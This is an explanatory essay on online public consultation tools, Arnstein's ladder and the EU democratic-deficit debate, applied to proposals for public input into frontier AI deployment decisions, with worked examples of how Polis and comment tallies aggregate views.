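# Online public consultation and the governance of AI deployment: what the evidence on digital participation shows

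## What are digital participation platforms, and what is the democratic deficit they are meant to reduce?

A digital participation platform is a website or app on which people comment, propose, vote or discuss to inform a decision. City councils, ministries and parliaments run such platforms between elections, and some political parties and social movements run their own. The wider practice is called e-participation. United Nations University's *From Participation to Power*, borrowing a 2013 UN definition, describes it as engaging citizens in policy, decision-making and public services through information technology.

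The hope behind digital participation platforms is older than the web. *Bridging the gap between “the platform society” and technopolitics* (Pinheiro Lopes, Baldi and Accornero, 2025), a review of 125 articles on digital democracy, traces it to the "teledemocracy" that enthusiasts expected from cable television in the 1980s. An industry has since grown up around the idea. Decidim, an open-source platform with roots in Spain's Indignados protest movement, now runs in more than 450 places. *Looking forward*, part of a 2025 guide from People Powered, an international network for participatory democracy, describes foundations that look after the open-source software and a European trade association for the commercial vendors. It also reports that some groups, especially outside rich countries, have more success with WhatsApp than with any dedicated platform.

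AI companies, scholars and governments now propose to ask the public, in similar ways, how powerful AI systems should be deployed. Whether that would help depends on what the tools let people do and what is missing without them.

### What participants can do

The simplest tool is the comment portal, where an agency posts a draft rule or plan, anyone may comment, and officials read the comments before they decide. On a petition site, the public picks the topic, and a petition with enough signatures gets a reply or a debate, depending on the local rules. The European Citizens' Initiative is the EU-wide example. Idea platforms ask an open question, such as what the city should do with a square, and let residents post proposals and support one another's. In participatory budgeting, residents suggest projects for a share of the public budget and vote on which to fund. With opinion-mapping tools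 such as the open-source Polis, people vote on each other's short statements, and the software groups participants by how they vote. An online assembly is a citizens' assembly held over video calls. Organisers draw a group by lot to mirror the population, and its members hear evidence, debate it and write recommendations.

The lottery (sortition) matters because the other tools normally rely on self-selection, and the people who choose to take part can differ a good deal from everyone else. Assembly members also deliberate, meaning that they hear information and reasons before they judge, whereas a comment portal only collects views. Decidim and Consul, another widely used open-source platform, combine several of these functions, so readers can't easily tell what an exercise offers from the name of its software.

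### Arnstein's ladder

The usual measure of citizen participation predates all of these tools. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted the practices in such programmes solely by how much power citizens actually held over the outcome.

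Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to engineer support or to correct the participants' attitudes. On the third, informing, officials tell people what will happen. On the fourth, consultation, they ask people what they think but keep the decision for themselves. On the fifth, placation, citizens have an advisory role. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism because officials remain free to ignore what they hear. Citizens gain decision-making power only from the sixth rung up. In partnership, the sixth, they share decisions with officials under rules that neither side may change alone. Delegated power gives citizens a clear majority of seats or a veto, and citizen control puts them in charge of a whole programme.

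Arnstein found examples of both weak and strong participation in New Haven, Connecticut. At one packed meeting, officials asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic and presented this as participation in planning. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. The residents had seen a good deal of this and demanded control. Their neighbourhood corporation ended up with $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board, which Arnstein classed as delegated power. In Philadelphia, residents won five of eleven seats, which she classed as partnership.

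The rankings below apply Arnstein's criteria to tools that did not exist when she wrote, and a reader could reasonably disagree with one or two of them.

| Tool | Usual rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comment portal | Consultation (4) | Officials may have to read and answer, but they decide |
| Petition site | Consultation (4) | Signatories choose the topic and may force a reply, nothing more |
| Opinion-mapping tool | Consultation (4) | The organiser receives a picture of opinion and may ignore it |
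| Idea platform | Consultation or placation (4–5) | Residents widen the list of options, and officials choose from it |
| Online assembly | Placation (5) | Members give long and informed advice, and officials judge it |
| Participatory budgeting | Partnership or delegated power (6–7) if the vote binds, placation (5) if officials may overrule it | Residents allocate the money, though officials set the sum and often screen the projects |

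A tool's place on the ladder depends on the promise attached to it. If a council bound itself in advance to adopt an assembly's recommendations, the assembly would move up to the seventh rung with no change to the software. A vote can also rank lower than it appears to. The Spanish party Podemos let its members decide questions online, but Pinheiro Lopes and colleagues recount that the leadership framed those questions to draw support for agendas it had already settled.

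Arnstein acknowledged some of the ladder's limits herself. A realistic version might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder also measures how much power is handed over, which is different from how much influence participants have. In Denver, planners meant to offer poor residents consumer education until the residents explained that the overpriced local shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead, so the residents changed the plan through consultation alone. *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (Fung, 2006) replaced the single scale with three: who participates, how they communicate and decide, and how their discussion connects to policy. A comment portal and an assembly, one rung apart on Arnstein's ladder, differ widely on Fung's scales.

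### The quarrel over the European Union

Arnstein also assumed that the people at the bottom should have more power. Scholars of the European Union have debated this assumption for decades under the heading of the "democratic deficit". The term refers to the gap between an institution's power and the control that the people it affects have over that power.

In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006), Follesdal and Hix summarized the complaint in five claims. European integration shifted power from national parliaments to ministers and officials. The European Parliament was too weak to make up for the loss. European elections were not really about Europe, because parties fought them over domestic issues. The institutions were too remote and unusual for citizens to understand. As a result, policy drifted away from what most voters wanted.

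Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of regulation, disagreed. In his view, the EU mostly corrects market failures, and policies that make some people better off and nobody worse off (Pareto-efficient policies) need expertise and consistency; a parliamentary majority would turn them into a fight over who gets what. Majone (1998) argued that independent agencies are accountable without elections if a statute fixes their aims, they must give reasons for their decisions, and courts can review those decisions. But he thought that when a regulator's decision raises a serious conflict of values, only politicians who answer to voters should resolve it.

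Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’*, went further and argued that the EU was legitimate when compared with real democracies instead of ideal ones. Its revenue could not exceed about 1.3 per cent of GDP. Everyday legislation needed between 74 and 100 per cent of the governments' weighted votes, and the ministers who cast them answered to voters at home. The EU acted most freely in fields like central banking and competition cases, which its member states also tend to shield from elections. Moravcsik thought they had good reason to, since few citizens have the time to master such subjects and minorities need protection from majorities. He added that small groups with intense interests can capture an open political process, so an insulated body may represent the majority better than an elected one.

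Follesdal and Hix agreed that policies that benefit some people and harm no one can be kept out of majority politics, and even that EU outcomes may be fairly close to what the median European voter wants. But they replied that most policies create losers as well as winners, and that good results so far do not guarantee good results later. They argued that the EU lacked contestation, meaning rival leaders with rival programmes whom voters could put in office instead. Without an opposition, citizens rarely hear the alternatives, so the system may partly cause the public indifference that Moravcsik treated as a fact of life.

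The two sides of this disagreement would value online consultation very differently. Majone would see it as a natural complement to reason-giving and judicial review, while Follesdal and Hix would argue that it cannot eliminate the democratic deficit because people cannot use a comment portal to vote anyone out of office.

### A company has no voters

The term soon spread beyond Europe. In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, Moravcsik asks the same question about international institutions in general. Applying the term to a private AI company is a further stretch, because the company has no electorate. When such a company makes a deployment decision about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, it decides whether to release the model, when, to whom and under what rules. Its directors answer to its owners, its customers can leave,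 and the law binds it. Someone who neither owns nor uses the model, but whose job or safety it may affect, can rely only on the law.

The case for insulated experts does not carry over well to AI companies, because it rests on delegation. A legislature gave the agency its powers for a stated purpose and, as Scharpf (2003) points out in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, can ordinarily take away its independence. An AI company, by contrast, decides whether to release a system because it built it. The remedy that Follesdal and Hix favour does not carry over well either, because there is no public office to contest.

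Scharpf wrote about governments, but his account suggests why a democratic deficit matters more at some firms than at others. The need for justification grows with the interests at stake, and it is greatest where a decision touches life, liberty, property or deeply held values. If releasing a model does that, Majone's own limit applies and elected politicians should settle the matter. The deficit would then lie partly with legislatures that have left the choice to companies, and a company's consultation would be at best a stopgap. Arnstein thought big business was likely to be the next target of demands for a share of power.

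### Kinds of legitimacy

Scharpf distinguishes two ways of justifying power. Input legitimacy comes from responsiveness to what the governed want, or "government by the people". Output legitimacy comes from effective solutions to their common problems, or "government for the people". In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, or governing *with* the people, which depends on how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open the process between input and output is. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, hold that bad procedure can cast doubt on a decision with public backing and good results, but good procedure cannot make up for the lack of either. For example, running a consultation scrupulously would not make up for ignoring its findings.

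All of these are normative standards, about whether people ought to accept a decision. Perceived legitimacy is about whether people do accept it, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. Perceived legitimacy may be enough for a government that needs obedience. *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) describes the function of legitimacy as voluntary compliance with unwelcome authority. But people can accept a process that gives them no power. Moravcsik observes that courts and bureaucracies are often more popular than legislatures, although voters do not control them, and he counts this in favour of insulated institutions. Arnstein, by contrast, complained that citizens came away from consultations having merely "participated in participation".

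The two senses are easy to confuse. Follesdal and Hix summarize Majone as believing that, with better procedures, the public "would or should" accept the EU. Surveys can test whether the public would accept it, but they cannot establish whether the public should.

### Who turns up

Even officials who mean to listen may not hear from the public at large. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which is that when a policy benefits a few people greatly and costs many people a little, the few are more likely to organise. If a rule is worth $10 million to each of five firms and costs 100 million consumers $1 each, the consumers lose twice what the firms gain. Yet each firm has good reason to pay for lawyers and submissions, while a consumer is unlikely to give up an evening to save $1, especially when she would save it anyway if others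 did the work.

Both sides of the EU debate accept that narrow interests can defeat the wider public, but they disagree about which institutions are more exposed to this. Moravcsik sees the danger in open politics and gives the example of trade policy, where protected industries beat consumers. Follesdal and Hix answer that producers also lobby independent regulators heavily, and that a system with many veto points lets a narrow group block what most people want, as the US gun lobby has done. Moving a consultation online makes it easier for both consumers and firms to take part, but doesn't change the difference in what each stands to gain.

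Organising is not a problem in itself, however, since a union or campaign group may be the only way a scattered public gets a hearing. Arnstein found that partnership worked best where residents had an organised base of their own, with money to pay their leaders and to hire and fire their own experts. About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of them angry residents had forced the city to do so. The term "capture" applies when an organised interest steers a process meant for the public towards its own aims.

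Any consultation, whether a ministry or a company runs it, therefore faces three tests. The first is whether the participants resemble the people whom the decision affects or are mostly those with spare time and a stake. The second is whether people accept the result, including those who lost and those who never took part. The third is whether the consultation changes the decision. Researchers call this uptake, the extent to which what participants ask for appears in the final decision. It is hard to establish because officials may have planned all along to do what the participants requested. The useful comparison is therefore between the final decision and either the draft that existed before the consultation or what similar bodies decided without consulting.

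## Who wants the public consulted on frontier AI, and about which decisions?

OpenAI offered to consult the public less than three months after it launched ChatGPT. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, its February 2023 blog post, described a chatbot that users could adjust to their own values within outer limits. Because its charter committed it to "avoid undue concentration of power", OpenAI wanted people who use or are affected by such systems to have some influence over the rules, rather than setting all the limits itself. It was therefore starting to pilot public input on system behaviour, disclosure (watermarks, for example) and "our deployment policies more broadly".

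OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 from the company's nonprofit arm for teams that would design a democratic process, try it on at least 500 people and report by October. OpenAI said on the same page that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but the grants covered the narrower subject of model behaviour, such as whether an assistant should offer emotional support, or whom it should draw when a user asks for a picture of "a CEO". OpenAI did not intend the answers to bind it, "at least for now".

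OpenAI gave a practical reason for the narrow scope. It can change a model's behaviour as participants recommend and compare the new version with the old one, but a release allows no such clean comparison because the company either launches the model or holds it back. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group deliberates and then decides, whereas under the grants the group would only advise. It listed manipulation by special interests and "participation washing" (consultation for show) among the dangers, and called the programme a complement to government regulation.

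### Five decisions behind one phrase

"Public input" in these announcements could mean input on at least five decisions, which differ in who makes them, how quickly, and whether anyone can reverse them.

A model's default behaviour is how it responds when nobody has told it to do otherwise, for instance whether it takes sides on a contested question. Developers write down the behaviour they want and train the model towards it. Anthropic calls the document for its Claude models a constitution. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) says that a small internal team wrote the January 2026 version with input from the model and a few outside experts. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, objects that small groups across the industry set such rules in private.

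Rules on permitted uses cover what customers may do with the model, such as whether a clinic may let it advise patients. OpenAI's safety teams write its usage policies and act against people who break them, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Companies can revise default behaviour and usage policies after a launch, so a six-month public process can still be useful.

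A risk threshold marks how capable a model may become in some dangerous field before the developer must add safeguards or withhold it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, for cybersecurity and for AI that improves itself. Each threshold combines a measurement with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The measurement needs specialists, but people without their expertise can help make the judgement.

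The fourth decision is whether to release a given model. OpenAI handles this internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI has since repeated that it will slow or stop the deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

The fifth is use in a public service, where a ministry, hospital or police force chooses whether to adopt a system. These public bodies usually answer to voters, directly or indirectly, so ordinary public consultation already has a role.

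*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to stating in advance what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Officials have to act fast in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their actions beforehand. By this reasoning, the public could help set a risk threshold before a release and review the release afterwards, but should leave the testing in between to others.

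### A council that picks constitutions

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, offers the most detailed plan for default behaviour. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council. A lottery would pick a representative group of 100 Americans to serve for two years. After a three-month course on AI, they would select three constitutions from a pool of candidates rather than draft their own. Candidates could come from frontier labs, a few research organisations, or members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate how models trained on each constitution perform, and could reconvene the council if advances in AI made one of the constitutions outdated.

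Labs would not have to comply, but the federal government would award contracts only for models trained on one of the three texts. Frazier expects few labs to turn down that business, and large firms and nonprofits to want the same standard. He prefers a new body to Congress partly because so many Americans distrust Congress that a large share would challenge its choice.

The council's choice would bind federal purchasing, which puts it nearer to Arnstein's delegated power than anything OpenAI offered in 2023. But its members would choose from options that other people had written, after a course that experts in government and industry had prepared. A campaign group with staff could also collect 100,000 signatures much more easily than a few worried citizens could. The council would have no say over releases, so a company could launch a model that followed none of the three constitutions,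 and everyone except the federal government could use it.

### A question for a billion users

Landemore argued for assemblies chosen by lot in June 2023, with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister (Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). In August 2026 she still thought a worldwide, in-person process would be best, but doubted there were years to spare for it. She proposes instead that AI companies ask their own users what they want the technology to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Landemore points out that no government, broadcaster or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once.

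The plan has three tiers, and each can correct the one before it:

1. Chatbots consult users, and language models condense the answers into an interim draft within months. The draft can show where regions disagree.
2. Participants discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and replace the parts that do not survive.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed a global assembly that ratifies, amends or supersedes the text. The United Nations would convene it, so that the companies do not end up owning what they started.

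No court could enforce the resulting "global constitution". Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate but governments and campaigners can cite against those that do.

Landemore acknowledges the weaknesses. Chatbot users are not a cross-section of humanity, though she replies that early democratic constitutions left out women altogether and later generations corrected them. *The Economist* compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey and found that many gave answers reflecting more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the survey's 88 countries, so a model that summarises opinion may distort it. Several models in dialogue would leave a fuller record than one, but a few labs would control all of them.

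That reply is only partly convincing. Women won the vote through campaigns and legislatures, which no founder could shut down the way one can shut down an online platform. The equivalent here is the third tier, which needs public money, official standing and a commitment to act on the results. Only governments can provide these. The questions are also very general. A sentence about what AI must never do, broad enough for most of the world to endorse, would guide default behaviour and perhaps usage policies, but it would not help a lab much in deciding whether to launch a particular model.

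### A witness to a slowdown

Seven weeks later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) called for a global citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower progress at the frontier, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that the race would continue anyway.

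Landemore and Tang describe a race between AI labs inside a larger race between the United States and China. American labs and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation of the race between labs, so a truce between the governments would take away the labs' best excuse. Landemore and Tang think both races look more like stag hunts than the prisoner's dilemmas people often take them for. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so people conclude that only a world authority could stop the races. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters who all keep to their posts bring down a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only after losing faith in the others.

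To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each lab, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down while the rival races is worth 0. If a lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, so the lab slows down only if *p* is above three-quarters. That threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If each of five rivals is independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is about 59 per cent, so the lab races even though it trusts each of them a good deal.

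Assurance would help, and Landemore and Tang think it requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. Verification is coming, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. But the labs engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival lab has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly could provide the missing credibility.

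A lot depends on the payoffs. Changing one number, so that racing while the rival holds back is worth 5, turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then the better choice at every value of *p*, and a trusted witness only tells each side when the other has slowed down. Landemore and Tang reject this picture because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Some of the players don't seem to share that belief about how dangerous the technology is. In September, President Trump dismissed a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. An assembly would also depend on the evaluators for its facts. It could make the verdict on whether a lab kept its word more believable, but a government that distrusted the evaluators' measurements would have no new reason to trust them.

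### A place at the United Nations

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. The Citizens' Track is a campaign to bring people who represent neither a government nor an organisation into the dialogue. Connected by Data, a British non-profit and the campaign's interim secretariat, started it that spring with partners including the Iswe Foundation. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) gives as the track's precedent a citizens' track on climate that began at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes the new track as an interface between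 the UN dialogue and public deliberation held elsewhere.

*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) urged the dialogue's co-chairs to make use of the public's wish to be included in the debate. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the white paper that the Citizens' Track on AI campaign published during the dialogue, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend infrastructure to link official processes with grassroots deliberation, and shared evidence for community assemblies. According to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026), they argue that participation would strengthen accountability, democratic oversight and legitimacy. Alongside its global aim, the campaign wants communities' decisions about AI to take account of everyone they affect. By September its organisers were working on a toolkit for community assemblies.

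The campaign has been more specific about where the public should be consulted than about which decision they should be consulted on. The Geneva meeting ended in a co-chairs' summary, which cannot hold back a model's release or change a usage policy. One of its themes was "multistakeholder engagement", the usual UN term for including companies, academics and campaign groups. Including people chosen by lot would go further than that. The local assemblies may have a more direct effect, because a council or hospital considering an AI system can act on what residents say before buying it.

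### Who would set the limits?

OpenAI's 2023 grants had left out risk thresholds, but the company addressed them on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that cautious labs fall behind without shared rules, and said its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

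According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure, and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal is less specific about who would decide. In Constantin's account, it says that "society" must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. "Society" could mean a legislature, a treaty conference, an assembly chosen by lot or the labs' own reading of public opinion. The statement's opening paragraphs call for people to remain in control but do not say what the public should do.

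Amodei has used similarly broad terms, writing in November that a constant theme of his essays is the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that nobody had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance (Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). It is hard to dispute that nobody has voted for this, but Lovely is guessing about how people would vote.

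*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes an institution that the labs are building themselves, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would fund it to coordinate incident reporting and the testing of models before deployment. Its founders cite FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI body would have no such overseer.

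| Decision | Proposals that reach it | Force of the public's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | OpenAI's 2023 grants; the Constitution Council; the consultation through chatbots | Binding on federal purchasers under the council, otherwise advice |
| Permitted uses | Some of the 2023 grant questions; the consultation through chatbots, in general terms | Advice |
| Risk thresholds | The global assembly on the pace of AI; OpenAI's 2026 limits, if "society" means the public | Depends on whether labs and governments accept it |
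| Release of a given model | OpenAI's 2023 principle of "strong public oversight"; the global assembly, indirectly | No procedure in the 2023 principle; indirect through any agreed slowdown |
| Use in a public service | The Constitution Council, for federal agencies; the Citizens' Track's community assemblies | Binding on federal purchasers under the council, otherwise advice |

Most of this effort goes into rules that would apply to many models at once. That suits slow processes, but very little of the effort addresses the release of a particular model, which is the decision that OpenAI's 2023 principle most plainly covered.

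### What the polls asked

Advocates of consultation often cite public opinion. Hendrix collected five national polls of Americans from 2026, and in each a majority wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% too quickly |
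| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
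| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the country's use of AI is advancing too fast, too slowly or at a suitable speed | 59% too quickly |

The wording of the question affects the results considerably. Quinnipiac and CBS News asked similar questions within a fortnight of each other, and 77 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 55 per cent of CBS's. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to wait and an end point for the wait, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Concern about the pace of AI crosses party lines. In three of the four polls with a breakdown by party, most Republicans also thought that AI was moving too fast.

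None of the five questions was about whether people want a say. Austin cites two results that come closer. Quinnipiac also found that 86 per cent would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and a *Wall Street Journal* poll found that 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation. Both results arguably show that people want somebody competent to take charge. A respondent could give either answer and be content with Majone's independent regulator or an ordinary act of Congress, without wanting to sit in an assembly or answer a chatbot's questions about AI. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls offer only "broad indicators" of how the public might judge particular proposals. To find out whether people want to be consulted, a pollster would have to name a decision, such as the release of a new model, and ask respondents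 whether the company, a regulator, elected politicians or a group of citizens like themselves should make it.

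## How do platforms turn thousands of contributions into one result?

Landemore's plan to consult chatbot users depends on language models being able to condense a vast number of answers into one draft. Ordinary consultations have the same problem on a smaller scale. A minister cannot read 50,000 submissions, so people or software must reduce them to a few pages, which leaves things out. There are four main ways to do this. Officials can sort comments into themes, a website can count clicks of support, software such as Polis can map patterns in votes, and a language model can write a summary or draft a common statement.

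### Comment portals

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted policy feedback, explains that US agencies proposing a rule must invite "data, views, or arguments" from anyone and answer the significant ones. Significance depends on the point being made rather than how many people make it, so an agency may have to answer a single letter that identifies a legal flaw but not a thousand copies of a slogan.

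British officials rely more on counting how many responses raise each theme. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the UK government's Incubator for AI, reports around 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Analysts first read a subset of the responses and list the recurring themes. A team learns the list, then reads the responses and tags each one with the themes it contains. The final summary shows how often each theme came up.

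Analysts can miss a rare point when they first draw up the list of themes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) says that the department's guidance recommends building the list using 100 to 200 responses. If one response in a hundred makes a point, a random sample of 150 has a 22 per cent chance of missing it. Analysts can add themes as they read on, but in larger consultations they sometimes read only a sample of the responses.

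Tagging also removes the reasons people gave and how strongly they felt, and the tags depend on who assigns them. When the Incubator for AI had two people check the same 17,000 responses, they chose identical themes for only 65 per cent. The Department for Transport therefore encourages its staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage. Such a percentage would in any case describe only the people who chose to respond.

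How often people raise a concern can be a poor guide to its importance. In the comments that *DOCKET* examined, businesses wrote mainly about cost, unions about safety, and law firms about whether the agency had the legal authority to act. No single group raised the full set of concerns. A tally would rank a legal objection near the bottom if only a few law firms made it, even if it was the most likely to defeat the rule in court.

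### Proposal platforms

The proposal sections of Decidim and Consul leave more of the sorting to participants, who click to support one another's ideas. The organiser sets a threshold of support and decides what proposals that reach it will get, for example a formal reply, a technical review or a place on a ballot.

A support count mixes up how much people like a proposal with how many people saw it. If a proposal needs 500 supports to advance, one that appeals to 5% of its 12,000 readers advances with 600, while one that appeals to 10% of its 4,000 readers stops at 400. The less popular proposal advances because more people saw it, having been posted earlier or placed higher on the page.

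If the site lists the most-supported proposals first, more people see them and they gain even more support. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe such "rich-get-richer" loops on social media, where a few accounts with huge followings dominate. A campaign group can start this loop on a consultation site by emailing its mailing list as soon as the consultation opens.

Organisers can weaken the effect by shuffling the order in which ideas appear or by dividing each idea's supports by its views. All Our Ideas, another consultation tool, shows people two ideas at a time and asks which they prefer, so an idea doesn't need existing supporters to do well. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, consider the tool ideal for setting priorities among ideas that participants already broadly accept.

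A simple count of supporters also leaves out opposition. A proposal that 600 people like and 5,000 would hate gets the same score as one that 600 people like and nobody minds.

### Polis

Polis records disagreement as well, because participants can vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They can't reply to a statement directly, which makes it harder to take the conversation off topic. The software also favours new statements: other things being equal, it gives a statement with no votes about 81 times the priority of one with a great many, and this boost fades quickly as votes come in.

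Small and colleagues set out what happens to the votes:

1. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and fills the remaining gaps with the average vote on each statement.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the middle, so the software pushes them back out (by a factor of two for someone who voted on a quarter of the statements).
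3. It groups nearby points by a method called k-means clustering. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one that gives the most compact and best-separated groups.
4. It picks out the statements that distinguish each group from everyone else, and scores every statement for agreement across groups.

The last score is the group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware". For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of agrees and 2 to the number of votes, then divides the first by the second. It multiplies the results for all the groups together:

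consensus = product over groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator gives a group that has not voted a value of one half and keeps a single vote from counting as unanimity.

Suppose that a group of 80 and a group of 20 all vote on two statements.

| Statement | Agrees in group of 80 | Agrees in group of 20 | Plain count | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
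| A | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 ≈ 0.54 |

A wins the plain count, but B wins easily on group-informed consensus. The consensus score multiplies together one factor from each group, regardless of group size. No factor exceeds 1, so the score can't be higher than the least enthusiastic group's factor. Under a plain count, the larger group's 76 votes would have carried A even if everyone in the smaller group had opposed it.

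This protects only the minorities that the software identifies as groups. People who vote with the majority on most statements but differ sharply on one will usually fall in the majority's cluster, where their objection has little effect on a large group's average.

The score can also favour bland statements. If a third statement, "The service should be safe", won 76 votes in the larger group and 19 in the smaller, it would score 0.85 and easily beat B, although it commits nobody to anything. A proposal that placed a real burden on one group would be unlikely to score well, however fair it was.

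Both tendencies appeared in a 2015 conversation about regulating Uber in the Taiwanese programme vTaiwan, whose influence on policy is a separate question. The pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups agreed that regulation should be fair but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. They also agreed on requiring liability insurance, a measure specific enough for a ministry to put in a rule.

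The Uber conversation also shows how much Polis discards. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements and the software dropped people with too few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. The two dimensions of the map captured about 28 per cent of the variation in their votes. Some of the rest was surely noise, but a reader who sees two neat camps can easily forget that the map leaves it out. Small and colleagues add that early statements still collect more votes than late ones, despite the boost for new ones, and that moderators can introduce bias.

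### The Habermas Machine

Polis produces a map and a ranked list, so someone still has to write the report. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explored using language models for this kind of work and found that quality suffered because the models could take in so little text at once. Models can now take in much more.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to have a model write the common statement itself. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

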